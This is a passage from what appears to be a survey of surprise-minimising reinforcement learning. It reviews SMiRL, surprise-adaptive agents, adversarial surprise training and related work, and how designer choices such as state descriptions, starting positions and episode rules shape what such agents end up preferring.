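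Neither kind of learning has become standard. In 2025, Torresan and colleagues wrote that designers generally still have to specify preferences in advance, citing Shin and colleagues and Pepper as exceptions. Some recent work adjusts existing preferences instead of learning them from nothing. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) studies simulated agents that give more weight to a pressing bodily need. The added weight helped in environments where the unmodified agent struggled, but reduced survival where the unmodified agent already coped, apparently because the modified agent committed too strongly to one need.

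### Preferring whatever is familiar

The most radical approach stipulates no preferences at all. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, short for surprise minimising reinforcement learning, reward an agent for being in states that resemble those it has already visited in the current episode:

r(sₜ) = ln p(sₜ | earlier states in the episode)

If a robot has been upright for nine of the ten moments so far, the reward might be −0.105 for being upright and −2.303 for lying down. Each new state changes the estimated distribution, so the agent also receives a summary of its history and can learn to account for these changes. Maximising this reward over an episode keeps the agent within a narrow range of states.

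This leads to useful behaviour in unstable environments, where things go wrong unless the agent prevents it. In Tetris, falling blocks fill the board, and an agent that clears rows keeps the board looking much as it did before. After training, the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly, about as well as an agent trained to avoid losing. It also learned to dodge fireballs in two versions of the shooting game Doom, and a simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff. Agents that sought novelty did badly in these environments. In Tetris they built increasingly varied piles of blocks, and the humanoid jumped off the cliff.

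SMiRL agents can also accept surprise now to avoid more later. In one game, enemies pursue the agent until it finds a safe room behind doors whose positions change. The best policy is to search for the doors, even though the agent sees unfamiliar things while searching. But the agent discovered this policy only when the researchers added a bonus for exploring.

To measure instability, Berseth and colleagues compared the entropy of the states visited by SMiRL agents, novelty seekers and agents that acted at random. They added the SMiRL agent's difference from the random agent to the novelty seeker's. A negative total means an agent can reduce entropy by more than novelty-seeking raises it. Tetris scored −10.4, while the Atari game Berzerk scored 14.3. The researchers expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games, where little happens until the player acts.

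Although SMiRL has no hand-written reward for the task, the designer still influences the goal. Berseth and colleagues chose environments because they were unstable, and they note that behaviour depends heavily on what the agent's state description includes. For example, an agent that can't sense fireballs has no reason to dodge them. The starting position also matters. The humanoid began on its feet, so standing was familiar, but if it had begun on the ground, lying still would have been the easiest way to avoid surprise.

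Designers can also choose the goal by adding states to the agent's history before it starts. Berseth and colleagues did this with pictures of Tetris boards, and the agent then arranged its blocks to resemble them. The initial history works as a preference distribution, so this is another way to specify preferences by hand.

In a static environment, an agent can minimise surprise by staying where it is. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, tested a surprise-minimising agent in a field of moving butterflies and in a static maze. It caught the butterflies, because their flight made the scene unpredictable, but stood still in the maze. An agent that maximised surprise found its way through the maze but did not catch the butterflies.

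Their solution lets the agent choose between the two objectives at the start of each episode. It learns to pick the one that changes the entropy of its states most, compared with acting at random. Suppose random behaviour gives an entropy of 2 nats, minimising surprise gives 1.9 and maximising it gives 3. The changes are 5 and 50 per cent, so the agent learns to maximise surprise. In the maze, only this agent and the pure surprise maximiser consistently reached the goal. The rule assumes that large changes in entropy come from useful behaviour. That held in the maze and with the butterflies, but an agent could also raise entropy greatly by breaking things.

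*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021) instead has two policies take turns controlling one agent. One is trained to reach surprising states and the other to avoid them. In a world with a noisy room and a dark one, the second policy first learned to go to the dark room, as a SMiRL agent can. It later learned to shut the door too, which made it harder for the first policy to get out. Competition led to more complex behaviour, although the second policy still headed for the dark room. Hugessen and colleagues consider this kind of training prone to instability.

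Surprise minimisation can also supplement a reward function. Berseth and colleagues found that adding it to the task reward sped up learning when the task was to avoid falls or deaths. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) adds it to the reward of an agent that sets energy prices. Results were best when the surprise term had a weight of about 0.12, and energy use became more consistent. In such systems, the reward defines the goal and the surprise term adds a general preference for familiar, stable conditions.

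The claim that an agent can do without reward still attracts support. In *Structural Plasticity as Active Inference* (2025), a network learned to balance a pole on a cart by reducing its own prediction errors, and did about equally well whether or not it was punished for failures. The researchers concluded that minimising surprise can be enough for some control tasks, because a balanced pole gives steady and predictable sensations. A pole lying flat would be just as predictable, but the standard version of this task ends the episode as soon as the pole tips too far, so the network cannot reduce its prediction errors by leaving the pole down. The designer's preference for an upright pole is built into that rule.
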